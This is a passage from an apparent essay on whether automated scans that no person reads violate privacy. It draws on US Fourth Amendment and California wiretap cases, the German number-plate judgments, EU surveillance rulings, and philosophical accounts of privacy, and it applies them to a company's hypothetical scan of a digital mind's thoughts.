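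Two other courts have allowed officers to open matched files. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a detective who did so had only confirmed what the match already showed. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Miller* (2020), where the defendant had not challenged the reliability of Google's matching. A Google employee had previously viewed another copy of each image, and the judges thought the match made it virtually certain that the defendant's files were the same.

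In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Google had reported four of Wilson's images with a label for the general type of content, but none of its employees had opened his files. The agent could not tell from the label exactly what the images showed, and learned that by opening them. The court also refused to treat an employee's earlier look at someone else's copy as a search of Wilson's. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith.

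As in *Warshak*, the claim that nobody has looked helps the user. Judges who treat a match as looking conclude that the officer adds nothing by opening the file, while judges who distinguish matching from looking require a warrant. A company that wants to say its scans read nothing should therefore accept that the first person to open the data starts a new search.

The reasoning in *Miller* would do little to support opening the digital mind's recording after a "yes". A hash match identifies an image that somebody has seen before, whereas an inspector looking for a criminal plan classifies thoughts that nobody has seen, and may misclassify them. Whoever opens the recording will also find the song and the quarrel, and so will be in the same position as the analyst who opened Ackerman's other attachments.

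Under a related rule, an official test that reveals only whether someone has contraband is not a search, because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing it. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a trained dog sniffing luggage in *United States v. Place* (1983) and to a chemical test for cocaine in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Comparing files with a list of illegal images comes close to such a test, but looking for criminal plans does not unless having a thought can be illegal, as having cocaine is.

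### AI that listens to calls

Newer cases concern software that transcribes or answers conversations, and many rely on California's wiretap law. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act covers anyone who "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. A business that takes part in a call does not count as eavesdropping on it under this section, so the suits often depend on whether its software supplier is a separate third party. Some judges treat the supplier as an extension of the business, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Others consider it a third party if it could use the data that way, whether or not it does.

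*Ambriz v. Google* concerned Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which companies including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot used in their call centres. According to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*, callers alleged that Google secretly monitored their conversations, using AI to transcribe and analyse them and suggest replies to the companies' agents. The court dismissed the first complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. On 10 February 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the amended complaint proceed.

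Lin adopted the capability approach from an earlier case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns suppliers that the ability to use the calls may be enough for a suit to survive at this stage, even if they don't use them. One surviving claim was that Google, by processing the calls with software, had wilfully attempted to learn "the contents or meaning of a communication in transit", in the words of FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*.

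Judge Susan Illston took the same approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* on 11 August 2025 (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). Taylor had phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and believed she was speaking to an employee. She alleged that ConverseNow's AI system intercepted the call, recorded her name, address and card details, and used such recordings to improve its services (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). A year earlier, another court allowed a claim against Peloton over AI chat software, finding that the complaint plausibly described the supplier as "more than a mere 'extension'" of Peloton (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action*, 2024). Like Koh's 2013 order, these rulings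 only let the cases continue.

Like Boyden's test, the capability approach depends on what could happen to the data and not only on what did. But Boyden's test requires that a person could become aware of the contents, while the capability approach requires only that a company could use them. A supplier might train its software on Taylor's order without any employee hearing her voice. On Boyden's view, she would have a privacy complaint only if the recording or the trained software could let somebody learn what she said.

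If the same approach applied to the noon scan, an inspector's supplier that could use the mind's thoughts to train a better inspector would count as a third party, even if it promised to take only the verdict and kept that promise. To avoid this, the supplier would have to build the inspector so that only the verdict could reach the supplier.

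## Interference: European courts on scans that find nothing

In the American cases, a scan matters legally if it acquires, reads or searches something. European courts ask first whether there has been an interference, so a scan can need justification even if nobody has read anything. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled twice on whether a scan that finds nothing is an interference, and reached opposite conclusions.

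Both cases concerned police cameras that read number plates. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) describes Bavaria's system. A hidden device records each passing car's plate, along with the place, date, time and direction of travel. Software then compares the plate with a police list of, for example, missing vehicles and wanted people. If there is no match, the system automatically and immediately deletes the record. If there is a match, an officer checks on a screen whether the software read the plate correctly. The officer deletes the record if the plate was misread. Otherwise, the police keep the data and may act on it.

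A driver whose plate produces no match is in nearly the same position as the digital mind after the noon scan. A machine has examined something about each of them and found nothing, and no person has learned what it examined.

### The 2008 judgment

The first case concerned laws in two German states, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. Drivers complained that the cameras violated their right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over information about themselves. German judges derive this right from the constitution's guarantees of personal freedom and human dignity.

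The Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) summarises the judgment. The right covers number plates even though anyone can see them, because people in public still have an interest in the state not recording information about them for further use. The judges therefore held that the interference occurred when the police kept a plate. From then on, the authorities could evaluate the data, and the driver's privacy and freedom were at risk.

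An unlisted plate posed no such risk if the police compared it promptly and deleted it immediately and without a trace. Both the law and the technology had to ensure that nobody could connect the data to the driver. The judges held that, under those conditions, a check that found no match was not an interference. They still struck down both laws, partly because the laws did not specify what the checks were for.

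This is a careful version of the claim that nobody has looked. Like Boyden's test for interception, it depends on what people could later do with the data, so a promise to delete the data would not satisfy it. But it also implies something odd. If two cars pass the camera a second apart and only the second is on the list, the police have interfered only with the second driver's rights, even though they did exactly the same thing to both drivers until the computer produced its answer.

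### Why the court changed its mind

The second case came from a man with homes in Bavaria and Austria who wanted Bavaria to stop scanning his license plates. He lost in three administrative courts. The second, the Bavarian Higher Administrative Court, agreed that a scan with no match was harmless, but thought the likelihood of a false positive was enough to make the scanning an interference. It found the interference justified.

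The Federal Administrative Court did not go even that far. It reasoned that an officer who looked at a false match did so only to correct the mistake and delete the data. A true match was impossible because the man's plate was not on any list. On this view, the police could scan him on every journey, and an officer could occasionally look at his plate, without interfering with his rights. The court therefore saw no need to decide whether the law authorising the cameras was constitutional.

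In December 2018 the Constitutional Court reversed that decision and abandoned the view it had taken in 2008. It held that recording a plate and comparing it with the list both interfere with the driver's rights, whatever the result.

The judges kept an exception for data that a system picks up unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and deletes at once without a trace. It applies only if the authorities have no interest in knowing the data. The police had a specific interest in every plate, because they wanted to know whether they were looking for that car or its owner. The plate scans therefore fell outside the exception, even when the system deleted the plate a moment later.

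The system also included innocent drivers by design. Police cannot find a stolen car by scanning only stolen cars, so the judges called the unlisted plates "a necessary and intended part" of the measure. They assessed it from the point of view of the police before the scan, when the police want to check every approaching car. The two drivers who pass a second apart are now treated alike, which removes the oddity of the 2008 judgment.

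The judges dealt with automation briefly, holding that it did not affect whether there was an interference and adding that it considerably expands what the police can do. An officer at the roadside who compared number plates with a printed list would clearly be checking those cars. It would be strange if replacing her with a machine that compares every plate meant that the police were no longer checking anyone.

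The remaining objection was that an unlisted driver suffers no inconvenience. The judges replied that the state has still checked the driver, who may continue unhindered only if the police records contain nothing relevant. In a free society, they wrote, people can generally move about without the state arbitrarily registering their movements or requiring them to prove that they are law-abiding. The check is therefore a burden in itself, in addition to anything that follows from it.

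This reply is the most ambitious part of the reasoning and the easiest to dispute, because a driver who never learns of the check and is never stopped seems to have been as free to drive as anyone else. But the court's conclusion doesn't depend on this reply alone. If the police need good grounds to set up a camera, they need them before they know which plates will match. A rule that counts only matches as interferences can't easily require grounds for the whole operation.

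The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court relied on false positives. That reasoning could have supported such a rule, but the protection would shrink as the software improved and disappear if it made no errors. The Constitutional Court's reasoning also applies to a scanner that makes no errors.

### What immediate deletion is worth

The judges distinguished Bavaria's number-plate cameras from speed cameras by the data they record. Both monitor everyone and single out a few, but a speed camera measures each car's speed without recording whose car it is, and takes a photograph only when it detects a violation. A number-plate camera records data that identify the owner from the start. Nobody looks at the law-abiding driver's data in either case, so the distinction depends on what the machine records.

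The judges still accepted that the weight of the interference is "significantly lessened" when the comparison takes seconds and the system immediately deletes an unmatched plate without anyone learning it. The weight was also reduced because plates are publicly visible and lead to the owner only indirectly. But the scanning was covert, affected large numbers of people who had given no cause for it, and could create a feeling of being watched, so the judges considered it an interference of considerable weight.

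The police may therefore use the cameras only on objectively defined grounds and to protect something sufficiently important, such as life, liberty or substantial property. They may not scan everywhere, and the list has to suit the purpose of each check. The court found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional but let most of them remain in force until the end of 2019 at the latest so that the legislature could replace them.

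Since 2018, the fact that nobody looked at the data can make a scan easier to justify under German law, but the police still have to justify it. American law does not treat a test that reveals only contraband as a search, so the police do not have to justify it as one.

### Bulk interception and the human reader

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in *Big Brother Watch*, where it did not accept the British argument that only selection for examination really mattered. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had put the argument more bluntly at a public debate in 2013. He suggested that people might be safer with computers, which are not conscious and "don't actually read the stuff", than with human readers, who might be tempted. Grossman, in *Automate and chill* (2013), replied that people still decide which searches to run, so the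 temptation remains. She added that it is no consolation that no human has read your email if automated processing puts you on a no-fly list. This second point is a good reply for people whom the computer flags, but a weaker one for those whose messages produce no result.

The judges' answer covers both groups, because they saw interference as beginning with the interception itself and growing at each later stage. The European Court of Human Rights added that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if the data are coded and only a computer can make them intelligible. Under the Pentagon's 1982 definition, by contrast, data had not been collected until they were intelligible.

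The government's argument was partly right, however. The judges thought that intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them was not a "particularly significant interference", and that the need for safeguards was highest when an analyst examined the content or the agency analysed information about a particular person. Human examination is therefore still among the most serious forms of interference, although interference begins much earlier than the government wanted.

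The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that the British bulk interception regime violated Article 8 (*UK surveillance regime*, 2021). It identified three fundamental deficiencies. A government minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to individuals did not need prior internal authorisation. All three concern decisions made before any analyst opens a message.

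The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that the Court's approach departs from an earlier ruling in the same case, which had treated access to the data as a further, separate interference. The German judges kept the stages separate in this way, counting the recording of a plate and its comparison with the list as two interferences. Placing all the stages on a single scale makes it easier to dismiss the early ones as slight. The European judges partly guarded against this by requiring national authorities to assess at each stage whether their actions were necessary and proportionate.

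### Traffic and passenger data

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, has considered scans that look for suspicious patterns instead of names on a list. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a French law that let the authorities require telecommunications companies to automatically analyse their customers' traffic and location data to detect possible terrorist threats. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where.

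The French scheme did not identify users unless the analysis flagged something. The Court still treated the data as personal, because the authorities could identify people later. It held that the analysis was an interference regardless of how anyone later used the data. The interference was particularly serious because the analysis covered everyone who used the services. Governments may order such analysis only when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

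In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the same court examined the EU's system for screening air passengers. Airlines send booking data to national police units, which check the data against databases and criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court upheld the system but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that human review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 to be false positives.

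The Court therefore required a person to review each positive result before the authorities act against a passenger. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged someone.

In the bulk interception case, examination by a person makes the intrusion worse, but in the passenger data case it protects the passenger from the machine's mistakes. A traveller whom the software wrongly flags is better off if somebody checks the result, even though a stranger then looks at an innocent person's booking. Someone who values the scan because nobody looks must either accept that a person will look at the data of everyone the machine flags or let the machine's mistakes stand.

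### Scanning private messages

EU legislators have applied the idea of interference to private companies in rules on scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. EU law protects the confidentiality of communications, but since 2021 temporary exceptions have allowed messaging and webmail companies to scan voluntarily. In March 2026 the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*), and the exception expired on 3 April. A replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, followed in July (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026) and is in force until 3 April 2028.

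The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) reproduces the text that Parliament approved. That text describes voluntary scanning as an interference with the rights of "all users", which includes those whose messages contain nothing suspicious. The German court took the same view of unlisted drivers, although here a company does the scanning and no authority has ordered it.

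The regulation requires companies to delete data immediately once they no longer strictly need it, including when the scan finds nothing. It also requires a person to confirm the suspicion before a company reports suspected grooming or an image that nobody has previously identified as abuse. It does not require this confirmation for known images. The regulation excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the sender and recipient can decrypt.

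The regulation also requires that programs that scan text be "not able to deduce the substance of the content" and detect only patterns that point to possible abuse. The legislators evidently thought that software is more intrusive if it can work out what messages mean, even if no person sees them. This distinction may be hard to draw in practice. For grooming, the regulation suggests risk factors such as a difference in age, but software that relied on those alone would have trouble distinguishing a groomer from an older relative.

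The permanent law, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and critics call "chat control", was still under negotiation in early December 2026. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament insists that companies monitor only specific users, and only with a judge's permission (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, Parliament would also limit searches to known material, while at least nine governments want them to include new material and grooming (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

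The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but the Irish presidency of the Council has since proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the interim regulation still applies until April 2028.

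Much of this dispute, like the number-plate cases, is about what grounds are needed for a scan. Parliament wants grounds for suspecting a particular person before anyone scans that person's messages. The German court required less of the police, allowing them to scan everyone who passed a camera provided they had good grounds for putting it there.

### The noon scan as an interference

Under the 2018 reasoning, the noon scan interferes with the mind's privacy even though the inspector outputs "no" and the company deletes the recording. The company wants to know whether this particular mind is planning a crime. It examines the song and the quarrel on purpose, because the inspector can't rule out a plan without going through the mind's other thoughts. Also, if the company would shut the mind down after a "yes", the mind keeps running only if the inspector finds nothing.

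The reasoning also helps with two difficulties that the American definitions left open. The first was how to distinguish the company's inspection of the mind from running it. The servers handle every thought for technical reasons, without anyone wanting to know its content, so running the mind resembles the cases the German exception covers. An inspector that works live and stores nothing falls outside the exception, because the company wants an answer from it. The second difficulty was that nobody knows in advance whether the verdict will be "yes" or "no". The German court assesses the scan by what was known before the result, so the company must be able to justify the scan whatever the verdict.

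The judges found an interference even though they accepted that nobody learns a number plate that produces no match. The company would therefore need a good reason for the scan even if nobody read anything. None of this shows that anyone has read the mind.

The comparison is limited because the German right protects human beings and binds the state directly, whereas the noon scan is a company's inspection of a digital mind. The message-scanning regulation shows that legislators can extend similar duties to companies. Extending the right to digital minds would require a separate argument that they have the kind of interests it protects.

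Thoughts also differ from number plates in ways that mostly make the noon scan worse. A plate is a short public label meant for identification, and the court counted its visibility in the state's favour, but the mind has shown its thoughts to nobody. The police compare a plate with an existing list, and an officer can correct a misreading by glancing at a photograph. The inspector has no such list, and somebody may have to go through the thoughts to correct a mistaken "yes", as reviewers go through the bookings of wrongly flagged passengers.

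The company might prefer to compare its inspector to a speed camera, since a narrow probe might respond only to criminal plans, much as the camera photographs only speeding cars. But the company knows whose mind it is scanning before it begins, whereas the camera measures a car's speed without identifying its owner. The company could try to remove this difference by giving the inspector unlabelled data from thousands of minds and looking up the owner only after a "yes". *La Quadrature du Net* suggests that this would not be enough, since the French scheme also withheld identities until the analysis flagged something.

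The court's other reason for treating speed cameras differently, that they target a risky activity, gives the company a better argument. The judges said that police may sometimes check people without specific grounds when the check concerns dangers that those people's own activity creates, such as a check for uninsured vehicles. If a mind is as dangerous as Bostrom and Shulman fear, the company could say that running it is a risky activity and that the scan checks for that risk.

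This would help to justify the scan, but the scan would still be an interference. It would also apply only to minds that really are dangerous. The court did not let the police cite the risks of driving to justify searching all drivers for wanted people, because such a search has nothing to do with those risks. A company that scanned a harmless mind for criminal plans merely because it could would be in much the same position as those police.

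## Access: whether privacy can be lost when no person looks

The European judges could find an interference without deciding whether the driver had lost any privacy, because they were asking what the state has to justify. The argument about the noon scan instead starts from the premise that to read a mind, someone must come to know its thoughts. People who accept this premise often also think that nobody loses privacy until someone else learns something. This view of privacy could be wrong even if the premise about reading is right. A thief who steals a diary and never opens it has not read it, but philosophers disagree about whether the owner has lost privacy.

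### Posner's two reasons

Soon after Americans learned that the NSA had been conducting domestic surveillance outside the framework of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Posner (2005) argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* that having computers sift the data first does not invade privacy. He explained that the computers look for names, addresses and telephone numbers that may have intelligence value. He reasoned that "a computer is not a sentient being" and that the sifting keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

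Only the point about sentience supports his conclusion that machine processing *cannot* invade privacy. A metal detector spares most airline passengers a search by hand, but some may still find it intrusive. Likewise, a filter that scans people's messages could be much less intrusive than a human reader and still take away some of their privacy.

Neither reason covers the messages that the computer selects for officers to read. Posner argued that the only valid ground for keeping officers from reading them was the fear that they would blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He thought this danger remote because American government had become "a sieve" that could not keep such an abuse secret. Even if he was right that the reading would do little harm, it could still invade privacy.

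Posner later defended a much broader programme, according to The New York Review of Books. Computers would screen every call and email in the country for suspicious patterns of words, and agents could follow up whatever the computers flagged. He weighed the harm to liberty, which he considered minimal, against the benefits to security. That position is easier to defend than the one he took in 2005, because it allows that scanning may harm people in some way.

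The law professor Daniel Solove answered the original article on the day it appeared, in a post that the Privacy + Security Blog reproduces. He wrote that the argument, taken to its extreme, would let the government install video cameras in everyone's home as long as only computers collected the footage. He also cited a 2004 medical records case in which Posner had written that disclosing a patient's record would invade privacy even if nobody could discover who the patient was. Solove found this hard to reconcile with the article, but the two are consistent if Posner assumed that people would read the records.

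A better objection is that most people would refuse a camera in the bedroom even on a firm promise that nobody would watch the footage. But they might refuse because the camera itself takes away their privacy, or because they expect somebody to break the promise.

### What internet users expect

Tokson agrees with Posner that people lose no privacy when only machines handle their information, but he wants to limit the government's access to it. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily disclose information to someone else lose the Fourth Amendment's protection for it. Almost everything people do online passes through a company's equipment, so many scholars assumed that the Constitution would protect none of it. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, Tokson replies that people whose information reaches only automated systems suffer "no cognizable loss of privacy". On this view,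 they have not yet disclosed anything to anyone, and the police still need a warrant.

Tokson supports the argument with a survey of internet users and other evidence about their behaviour, from which he concludes that they distinguish sharply between disclosure to humans and to machines. *Exploring Privacy Implications of Devices as Social Actors* (Keleher, 2023) offers some contrary evidence from an online survey, which suggested that people's privacy behaviour towards computers, smartphones and digital assistants follows the same social principles as their behaviour towards other people. Both findings could be true, since someone might mind disclosing things to a machine less than to a neighbour and still be guarded with it.

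*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people may tell conversational AI systems more than they would tell another human. This may be because they feel unobserved, as Tokson's argument would predict, or because they have come to trust the system as they would a friend.

Evidence about whether users mind being scanned matters in American constitutional law, which protects reasonable expectations of privacy. It is less useful for deciding what privacy is, because users who don't mind a scan may be right that they lose no privacy, or they may not know what the scanner can infer.

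### The access account and the control account

According to the access account, a person loses privacy over a piece of private information if and only if someone else actually accesses it. According to the control account, privacy is control over one's information or over who can get at it. On the usual version of the control account, a person who loses that control loses privacy even if nobody looks. Julie Inness, one of the account's leading defenders, describes privacy as a freedom that gives an individual control over the boundary between the public and the private in certain areas of her life.

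Philosophers test the two accounts with threatened-loss cases, in which someone knows that private information is there and could easily get it, but does not look. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device for looking through walls. Closing the door no longer stops him from looking at her, so she has lost control. Thomson held that he does not violate her right to privacy until he trains the device on her house.

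Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, gives the example of leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. He panics, but she explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and never opened it. Macnish thinks he has lost no privacy, although he had no control over the diary for half an hour.

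He then varies what the stranger does. If she reads the diary out of curiosity, lies about it and never tells anyone, he has lost privacy but suffers nothing further. If she reads it and demands £100,000 for her silence, he has lost both privacy and security. She might also demand the money without reading a word, guessing from his face that the diary contains something embarrassing. He would then have lost no privacy, but he would be in much more trouble than if she had read it and kept quiet.

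Macnish concludes that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. The diary case shows at most that control is not necessary, because the owner can lose control and keep his privacy. To show that control is not sufficient, Macnish needs a case where someone keeps control but loses privacy. The best candidate in his paper is a person who chooses to show a friend an intimate letter. He thinks she gives up some privacy in return for closeness, while Inness thinks she has included the friend in her privacy and lost none. People's intuitions differ here, so the letter is weaker evidence than the diary.

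Inness also objects that the access account treats real violations as mere threats. Suppose a woman sees a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hides under the bed before he can see her. She would surely say he was invading her privacy. Macnish replies that the man has invaded a private space by looking into the bedroom, even though he has learned nothing about her.

This reply could matter a great deal for a digital mind, which has no place more private than its own processing. An inspector that went through that processing might invade the mind's space even if nobody learned its thoughts. But Macnish applies the access account to space as well, so the mind would lose this privacy only if somebody entered. Whether software can enter a space in the relevant sense is no clearer than whether it can access information.

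### Macnish on the NSA

Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ had collected huge quantities of data, only some of which their analysts had looked at. Critics called this a massive invasion of privacy, while officials denied it. Macnish suggests they disagreed because the critics were assuming the control account of privacy and the officials were assuming the access account. He accepts the access account, so he thinks no privacy was lost when the agencies stored a message that nobody accessed.

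Macnish does not think this excuses the agencies. An agency that holds people's information leaves them less secure, as the blackmailer does when she bluffs about the diary, and also puts them at risk. While the diary's owner keeps it, he decides whether to reveal its contents, and both the benefits and the harms fall to him. A stranger who has it can sell the contents and leave him to bear the harm. People who don't know whether the state has looked may also act as though it has, for example by staying away from a lawful demonstration. Macnish calls the dispute about privacy "a red herring" because it lets the agencies answer the weaker complaint.

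The same analysis applies to the recording of the noon hour. As long as the company keeps the recording, it decides whether to look and stands to benefit, while any harm would fall on the mind. On Macnish's view, the mind would have a serious complaint before anyone opened the recording, but not a complaint that it had lost privacy.

The noon scan itself is harder for him to judge. He assumed throughout that a human does the accessing, but acknowledged at the end that the agencies' computers had searched the stored data for keywords. If a computer's access counts, he wrote, there had been "a gross violation of privacy" covering everything the computers searched. The diary example can't settle this, because the stranger never opened the diary. A closer comparison would be a stranger who feeds every page through a scanner that beeps if the diary mentions a theft. The threatened-loss cases help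 us judge the recording before the inspector starts work, but they help very little in judging what the inspector then does.

### Menges's version of control

The philosopher Leonhard Menges agrees that the owner of the unopened diary has kept his privacy, but argues that we can still think of privacy as a particular kind of control.

Menges takes his distinction between leeway control and source control from the debate about free will. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a neurosurgeon secretly puts a chip in a voter's brain. If the voter shows any sign of choosing a candidate the neurosurgeon opposes, the chip will make him choose the one the neurosurgeon prefers. The voter chooses that candidate for his own reasons, so the chip does nothing. He could not have voted otherwise, but he still seems responsible for his vote. He lacks leeway control, the ability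 to choose between alternatives, but he has source control, because the vote came from him in the right way.

Menges proposes that privacy is source control over information. A person has privacy with respect to some information as long as she is the right kind of source of any flow of it to someone else. He doesn't fully define the right kind of source, but one of his models is informed consent. Someone who tells a friend a secret intentionally, voluntarily and with an understanding of what she is doing is the right kind of source, but she isn't if the friend finds the secret by going through her desk.

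Menges imagines that the NSA holds data that would show that a woman named Anna emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. She can't stop the agency from looking, so she has lost leeway control. But until somebody looks, she can still be the one who tells them about the email, so she keeps source control and therefore her privacy. Menges reaches nearly the same conclusion as Macnish about bulk collection, and agrees that it may be wrong for other reasons. He adds that people need protection from the power such data give to whoever holds them, a reason Macnish does not discuss.

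Someone who wants control over her diary may feel that Menges offers her very little, because she keeps source control even while a stronger stranger sits with the diary and intends to open it. Menges accepts that some people will see a loss of privacy here, but he thinks she has lost something else that matters more. Asgarinia, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, goes further and argues that source control and actual access are "extensionally equivalent", meaning that they pick out the same cases. The letter shown to a friend seems to be an exception, since Macnish sees a loss there and Menges doesn't, but the two accounts agree about information that someone takes without asking.

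### The noon scan under each account

If only people count as gaining access, the accounts give the following results. "Leeway control" is the usual version of the control account.

| Case | Access | Leeway control | Source control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger keeps a lost diary shut | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| The stranger reads it unasked | Loss | Loss, which began earlier | Loss |
| The owner freely shows a friend one page | Loss | No loss | No loss |
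| The company records the mind's hour and nobody looks | No loss | Loss, if the mind had control to begin with | No loss |
| The inspector scans the hour, outputs "no" and the company deletes the recording | Loss of what the "no" reveals | Loss, if the mind had control to begin with | Loss of what the "no" reveals |
| A technician opens the recording unasked | Loss of what the technician learns | Loss, which began earlier | Loss of what the technician learns |

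The access account and Menges's account both imply that the song and the quarrel remain private. Both also imply that the mind loses some privacy, because the company learns what the "no" reveals and the mind did not choose to tell it.

The leeway account seems to offer the mind the most protection, but it has a difficulty that rarely arises for human beings. A person who writes a diary starts with control over who reads it and may later lose that control, whereas a mind that runs on the company's servers could never have stopped the company from recording its thoughts. If privacy requires that ability, the mind had no privacy from the company before noon, so the scan took none away. A defender of the account could answer that rules can also give a mind control, as when a law or a contract forbids the company to look without permission. The scan would then take away the mind's control by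 breaking the rule. But the mind's privacy would depend on such a rule existing and on the company obeying it.

The control accounts may show that somebody can lose privacy before anyone knows anything, but they don't show that anyone has read the unopened diary, so they don't threaten the premise about reading. An opponent of that premise has to find something other than a person's knowledge that could count as reading.

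### A computer and a watching dog

When Google introduced advertising in Gmail, one of its executives compared worrying about a computer reading your email to worrying about your dog seeing you naked. Schneier (2014) discussed the comparison in *Surveillance by Algorithm* after Snowden's documents revealed that GCHQ had collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users, including many sexually explicit ones.

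A dog cannot remember the details of what it saw or tell anyone about them, but a computer might keep a copy or alert somebody. The person being watched cannot check whether it does, whatever its operator has promised. Hackers might steal the stored data, the company might use it for something else, and the FBI might demand it. In Schneier's view, this is surveillance even if nobody looks at the data, because "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance".

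The dog is also a problem for Posner, because it is sentient and does look. If people lose no privacy to their dogs, sentience can't be all a computer would need to invade their privacy. The dog doesn't understand what it sees and can't pass it on.

Schneier concedes that nobody would need to worry about a computer that was as isolated as the dog. The noon scan comes closer to this than Gmail did, since only one word leaves the machine. Unlike a pet, though, the inspector answers a question for a company that will act on the answer. This makes it more like a sniffer dog, whose handler opens the suitcase when the dog reacts. Schneier's worries about theft and later demands no longer apply to the song if only the verdict ever gets out, but they do apply if the mind has only the company's word for that.

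Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues more directly against the importance of sentience. In *Computers vs. Humans*, Stanley (2012) quotes Heather MacDonald, a defender of a proposed system for profiling airline passengers, who wrote that the computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". He thinks this is beside the point, because although a cleverer eavesdropper will notice subtler things, such as sarcasm, a stupid one that takes the sarcasm literally may do more damage.

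*Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)* (2012) argues that people care about eavesdropping because of its consequences. They speak freely in front of someone who doesn't know their language, and will tell a stranger in a stuck lift things they would hide from a colleague. People used to have no reason to be careful around computers, because nothing followed from what computers registered. Once a computer can alert an analyst, or other computers that will make later decisions about the same person, people have the same reason to be careful around it as around a human listener. The essay calls the feeling that sentience makes the difference "an illusion".

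Stanley describes well what people fear, but his account gives the wrong answer in both of Macnish's harder cases if it is used as a test for loss of privacy. The stranger who reads the diary and never mentions it has caused no consequences, but most people would say that she has taken some of the owner's privacy. The bluffing blackmailer causes serious consequences without learning any of his victim's secrets. Stanley could reply that being known by somebody is itself a consequence. But then it would matter again whether a person or a computer does the reading, because it is not obvious that the computer knows anybody.

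His argument does show why the mind should care about the noon scan. If a "yes" means the company will shut the mind down, an hour under the inspector is far more dangerous to it than an hour with a talkative stranger, however little the inspector understands.

### Access by software

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, argues against defenders of automated surveillance that it breaches privacy whether or not the machine understands the personal data it analyses. If the machine understands the data, it breaches privacy itself. If it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. Müller concludes that data mining should face the ordinary legal limits that apply to access by people.

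The half of Müller's argument about machines that don't understand what they scan applies only to the people they flag. Müller points out that a program looking for something rare and dangerous has to flag people broadly, so a human will examine many innocent people. But nobody completes the analysis of an email that the program passes over, and no person needs to look at the song when the inspector outputs "no". Müller's argument therefore covers unflagged people only if the machine understands what it scans, which raises the separate question of whether an advanced inspector is itself a someone.

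Register and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. A system has weak access when it acquires someone's personal information, while strong access requires another subject to perceive or understand it. Both diminish privacy, but they matter for different reasons. Some people value not being known, and only strong access can take that from them. Privacy also protects people from what others might do with their information, and weak access can be enough to remove that protection. For example, an algorithm could use personal data to refuse someone a mortgage without any human being involved.

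The distinction fits the noon scan well. If the inspector has only weak access, nobody knows the song, and the mind keeps whatever value there is in that. It still loses some protection, because a decision about its future now depends on its private thoughts. But weak access should be defined as obtaining the thoughts for some further use. Otherwise, simply running the mind would count as a loss of its privacy. Macnish would object to the broad notion of access. Register and colleagues report that he argued in a later paper that a recording camera does not by itself have access to anything.

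If the theory of extended cognition is right, a person might have strong access through software. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He always carries it, consults it easily and trusts it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he therefore believes a museum is at the address in his notebook even before he looks it up. If a notebook can be part of a person's mind, perhaps an analyst's software can be too. The software's access would then be the analyst's, so a person would have looked.

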